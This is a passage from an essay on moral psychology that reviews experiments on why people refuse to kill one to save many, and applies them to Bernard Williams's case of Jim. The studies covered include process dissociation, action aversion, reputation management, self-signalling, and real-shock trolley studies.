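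To separate these possibilities, Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, used *process dissociation*, a method from memory research. They gave people pairs of similar dilemmas. Causing harm leads to the best outcome in one dilemma of each pair but not in the other, for example because the soldiers only want to steal the group's food.

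The method assumes that a utilitarian inclination decides a person's answer with probability *U*. If it does not, an aversion to causing harm decides the answer with probability *D*. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

- When harm does not lead to the best outcome, both inclinations oppose it, so the person rejects it with probability *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*.
- When harm does lead to the best outcome, only the aversion to harm opposes it, so the person rejects it with probability (1 − *U*)*D*.

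Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves *U*. Suppose someone rejects 80 per cent of the pointless harms and 50 per cent of the useful ones. Then *U* is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and *D* is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. The table compares her with two other people:

| | Pointless harms rejected | Useful harms rejected | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Beth | 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.71 |
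| Carla | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

All three accept half of the useful harms, so the old method gives them the same utilitarian score. But Anna is as ready to smother a baby for no purpose as to save a group, while Carla never accepts a pointless harm and is deeply divided about the useful ones.

Conway and Gawronski found that people with a stronger moral identity tended to have stronger utilitarian and deontological inclinations (*U* and *D*). These inclinations conflict when harm is useful, so their effects partly cancel out. Conway notes in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* that the link with moral identity was hard to see in people's overall answers. He also found that people with psychopathic or Machiavellian traits approve of useful harms more often because of a low *D* rather than a high *U*.

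If this is right, people who care a lot about being moral do not all agree with Jim, and his moral identity may incline him both to kill and to refuse.

The two numbers are not very precise, because researchers often use only ten dilemmas of each type, as in *The impact of adolescent clinical depression and depressive symptoms on moral thinking* (2025). If Beth changed her answer to one of the pointless harms, her *U* would drop from 0.3 to 0.2 and her *D* from 0.71 to about 0.63. *D* also covers several things, including respect for a moral rule, disgust and a preference for doing nothing. In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) defend a later method that estimates the preference for doing nothing separately.

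In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports a study in which people who thought about reasons for their answers became more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences and no more inclined to do nothing. This counts against the view, held by some psychologists, that refusal is a quick emotional reaction that careful thought can overcome. Jim's refusal could therefore survive reflection, though the study does not show whether it should.

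### Recoiling from the act

A high *D* could come from concern for the victim or from horror at doing the deed. The psychologist Fiery Cushman and his colleagues separated these in *Simulating Murder* (2012). They asked people to carry out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face. Everyone knew that nobody would be hurt, but the participants' blood vessels still narrowed, a sign of stress. They narrowed more than when people watched someone else make the same attacks or did equally strenuous things that did not look harmful.

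Cushman (2013) explains such reactions with a distinction from research on learning. People can value an action by working out what it will lead to, or they can learn from experience to value the action itself, without keeping track of what made it good or bad. A man who once burnt his hand on a stove may flinch from touching it even when he knows it is off, and firing a gun at a face may feel terrible in the same way.

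In *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) developed a questionnaire to compare people's aversion to harmful actions with their aversion to seeing others in pain. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people who disliked the thought of actions such as stabbing an actor in the neck with a fake knife were more likely to reject killing in moral dilemmas, but people who disliked seeing others in pain were not.

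The summary suggests that wanting to avoid being a murderer may matter more to people's judgments than wanting to avoid witnessing a murder. I doubt the evidence shows this, though it would be striking support for the view that refusal is about oneself. Someone who shrinks from stabbing an actor with a fake knife knows that doing so won't make him a murderer. He dislikes the action and need not be thinking about his character. His motive does not fit Williams's distinction very well, since it is neither concern for the actor, who is in no danger, nor concern for his own moral self-image.

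Later work found that concern for the victims also plays a part. Reynolds and Conway (2018), in *Not just bad actions*, argue that concern about bad outcomes contributes to rejecting harm too. According to SPSP, Conway and his colleagues ran two further studies and got the same results as Miller's team when they looked only at overall answers. When they used process dissociation, they found that people who hate to see others in pain had a stronger wish both to avoid causing harm and to bring about the best outcome. The two wishes had cancelled each other out in the overall answers, as the effects of moral identity had.

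Miller and Cushman (2013) argue in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* that we condemn other people's harmful acts partly because we would find them horrible to perform ourselves. Readers who imagine pulling the trigger may therefore think Jim should refuse, even if the prisoners' deaths upset them just as much.

### Looking good to other people

People tend to trust someone who refuses to sacrifice one person to save several, at least in some cases, so people may gain by refusing in public. In *The strategic moral self*, Rom and Conway (2018) ran seven studies to test whether people know this and make use of it.

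In the first study, which Rom describes in *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, two hundred Americans read about the crying baby. Some learned what a student called Brad had decided, then rated him. On a seven-point scale, they gave him 5.0 for warmth if he refused to smother the baby and 4.0 if he was willing to, but they thought him more competent if he was willing. Other participants made the decision themselves and predicted how people would see them. Those who refused expected 5.2 for warmth, and those who were willing expected only 3.4.

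In three of the later studies, people adjusted their answers to appear warm or competent, depending on which would make a better impression. They did this only when their answers were public.

So a wish to impress others affects what people say about killing, but this helps the utilitarian less than he might hope. The wish can lead people to accept a killing as well as to reject one, since someone who wants to seem decisive has a reason to say he would smother the baby. And because people did not adjust their private answers, the wish does not easily explain a private refusal. Jim might still care what people at home will think, but the villagers are his only audience in the square, and they would think better of him if he shot.

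A third group in the first study made the decision and then rated their own warmth. Those who refused gave themselves 5.7 and those who accepted gave themselves 5.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only fourteen people in this group refused, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. But if people can choose to smother a baby in a hypothetical case and still think of themselves as warm, protecting that self-image gives them little reason to refuse.

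### Choosing in order to think well of oneself

People may try to impress themselves even when nobody else is watching. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain this in *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011) by supposing that people are unsure how good they are and later judge themselves by what they did. People can then choose an act partly for what they will later conclude about themselves from it, which economists call *self-signalling*.

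As a simplified example of self-signalling, suppose half the people in a town care a lot about strangers and half care a little. Helping a stranger takes 5 units of effort. It is worth 8 units to those who care a lot and 2 to those who care a little, so without self-signalling only those who care a lot would help. Now suppose that people later forget how they felt and remember only what they did, and that being certain of caring a lot is worth 4 units to anyone.

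1. If only people who care a lot helped, anyone who had helped could later be certain of caring a lot. Someone who cares a little would then gain 2 + 4 = 6 by helping. This is more than the cost, so he would help too.
2. If everybody helped, having helped would prove nothing. A helper would think there was a one-in-two chance that he cared a lot, which is worth 2 units. Someone who cares a little would gain only 2 + 2 = 4, so he would not help.
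3. The town settles down when a third of those who care a little help. Three-quarters of the helpers then care a lot, so someone who cares a little gains 2 + 3 = 5 by helping, which exactly covers the cost.

As a result, two-thirds of the town helps instead of half. The extra helpers do it for their self-image, and they would stop if they could take the drug from Jim's case that erases every memory of what he did.

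Self-signalling favours refusal only if Jim will later see his refusal as a sign of goodness. He might see it as cowardice, or remember chiefly that he let twenty people die. The model predicts that he will be drawn to whatever he believes a good man would do, which could be either to kill or to refuse. Bénabou and Tirole also use the model to explain taboos. A man may refuse even to hear an offer because he would think less of himself for considering it. If Jim walked away before the captain had finished speaking, this might be why, and the prisoners could fairly complain that he hadn't heard the offer out.

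Armin Falk, another economist, tested the effect of self-image in *Facing Yourself* (2021). Participants decided whether to give another person a painful electric shock for money. Some saw live video of their own face while they decided, and others saw a neutral video or none. Those who saw themselves were less likely to give the shock. This is good evidence that attention to oneself can prevent harm, but all the participants could gain by causing pain was money for themselves, whereas Jim would be saving lives.

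An experiment published in *Cognition* in 2019 comes closer to his choice. According to Positively Positive, a well-being website, half of the participants answered moral dilemmas in front of a mirror, while the other half faced the back of one. Those who could see themselves were more averse to causing harm, but no more or less inclined to bring about the best outcome.

The experiment cannot tell us whether people refuse to kill in order to admire themselves, as critics could argue, or whether the mirror reminds them of standards they already have. There is also some evidence against the idea that people keep a private record of how good they are. If they did, we would expect *moral licensing*, where people behave worse after a good deed, to occur even when they are alone, but it appears mostly when other people are watching.

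More specific identities may have clearer effects. *When You Think of and Identify Yourself as a Nurse* reports that people who identify as nurses become less utilitarian and more deontological, meaning readier to follow moral rules whatever the consequences, perhaps because nurses have a fairly definite idea of what they must never do to a patient. Someone who thinks of himself only as a good person has no such idea, which may be why moral identity in general is associated with both deontological and utilitarian inclinations.

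### Real shocks

These findings would matter less if people's answers to imaginary cases were unrelated to what they would really do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory with two cages of mice. The experimenter said that five mice in one cage would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in twenty seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other cage. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only imagined the situation, and 34 per cent of them said they would not press the button. In the laboratory, only 16 per cent of students did not press it.

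The students in the laboratory had filled in Aquino and Reed's questionnaire one to two weeks earlier, and neither part of it predicted whether they pressed the button. Their empathy for animals didn't predict this either, although students with more empathy felt worse about the choice. Students who had approved of sacrificing one person in imaginary dilemmas were not significantly more likely to press the button, but they were quicker to press it and had fewer doubts.

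Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may be more concerned with displaying virtue when they answer an imaginary dilemma than when they face a real one. That fits Rom and Conway's findings on public answers, but the experimenter stayed in the room while the students made the real choice, so they had an audience too. A simpler possibility is that people find it hard to imagine five frightened animals until they see them.

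Critics of the experiment, including Bialek (2019), defended the use of imaginary dilemmas. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, replied that their sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small link between imaginary and real choices. But only about thirty students refused to press the button, so it is hard to say much about what refusers have in common. And many people who would never harm a person to help others would not object to harming a mouse for the same reason.

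Bostyn and his colleagues have since repeated the experiment with people. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports on 794 participants, who could let two volunteers receive a painful shock or choose to have a third volunteer shocked instead. This time the shocks were real, and answers to imaginary dilemmas did predict the choice, but only moderately. How close the participants were to the volunteers made no significant difference. By contrast, *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people who feel physically closer to a potential victim are less willing to sacrifice them.

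When participants faced the same choice a second time, about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Someone whose self-image rules out shocking an innocent volunteer should refuse both times. Many participants were evidently not thinking that way, although treating people fairly by taking turns is much easier when nobody dies.

The participants' explanations are the closest we have to testimony from real people in Jim's position. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, quotes one who would not "actively cause harm to anyone", which is close to what Jim says. Another thought that fate had decided where everyone sat and "did not want to be responsible" for choosing the victim. This second participant was thinking about himself, but he seems to have wanted to stay uninvolved, a motive that critics who look only for vanity would miss. That motive is no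 better than vanity as a reason for Jim to refuse, because the captain has already involved him.

People seem to refuse much less often when the victim would lose only money. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the trolley tracks with one-dollar bonuses belonging to other participants. When there were bonuses on both tracks, well over four-fifths of the 301 participants always chose to destroy the smaller number. Their answers to life-and-death dilemmas four to five years earlier still predicted some of their choices. A measure of good character from the earlier study, which included a trait called Kantianism, did not predict who would refuse. With so little at stake, most people apparently do not object to making one person lose out so that several others gain. If so, people who refuse to kill one person to save five are probably objecting to something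 about killing or violence, rather than to every such exchange.

### Causes and justifications

What leads people to an answer is different from what makes it right. A boy who learns that seven eights are fifty-six only to impress his teacher still has the correct answer. So a utilitarian can't use the fake gun to dismiss Jim's horror as a reflex that occurs even when nobody is in danger. Nor can Jim's defenders discredit the case for shooting by pointing out that people with psychopathic traits are readier to accept killing.

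The cause of a belief matters when we have little else to go on. If people learn to dread firing guns at faces because it nearly always causes terrible harm, their dread is a good guide in ordinary life, and a man who feels it should think very hard before he overrules it. But on Cushman's account, this kind of dread attaches to the action without representing what made it bad. Jim would presumably feel much the same dread if the prisoner were in no danger, or if shooting him saved nobody. He therefore cannot use it to tell whether the nineteen lives and the prisoners' begging make the shooting right.

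Similarly, evidence that people refuse out of vanity does not show that refusing is wrong, since a refusal can be right even if the motive is bad. And even if everyone willing to kill the sixth victim acted out of compassion for the five, that would not make the killing right.

A discovery about motives would damage Jim's case only if his defence depended on his motive. If he tells the prisoners that he is thinking of the man he would have to shoot, but he would shoot at once if he were sure of a hero's welcome, he has misled them and perhaps himself. People shift their public answers often enough that he should take this possibility seriously. But he cannot learn from the experiments whether it is true of him, because they measure averages across many people.
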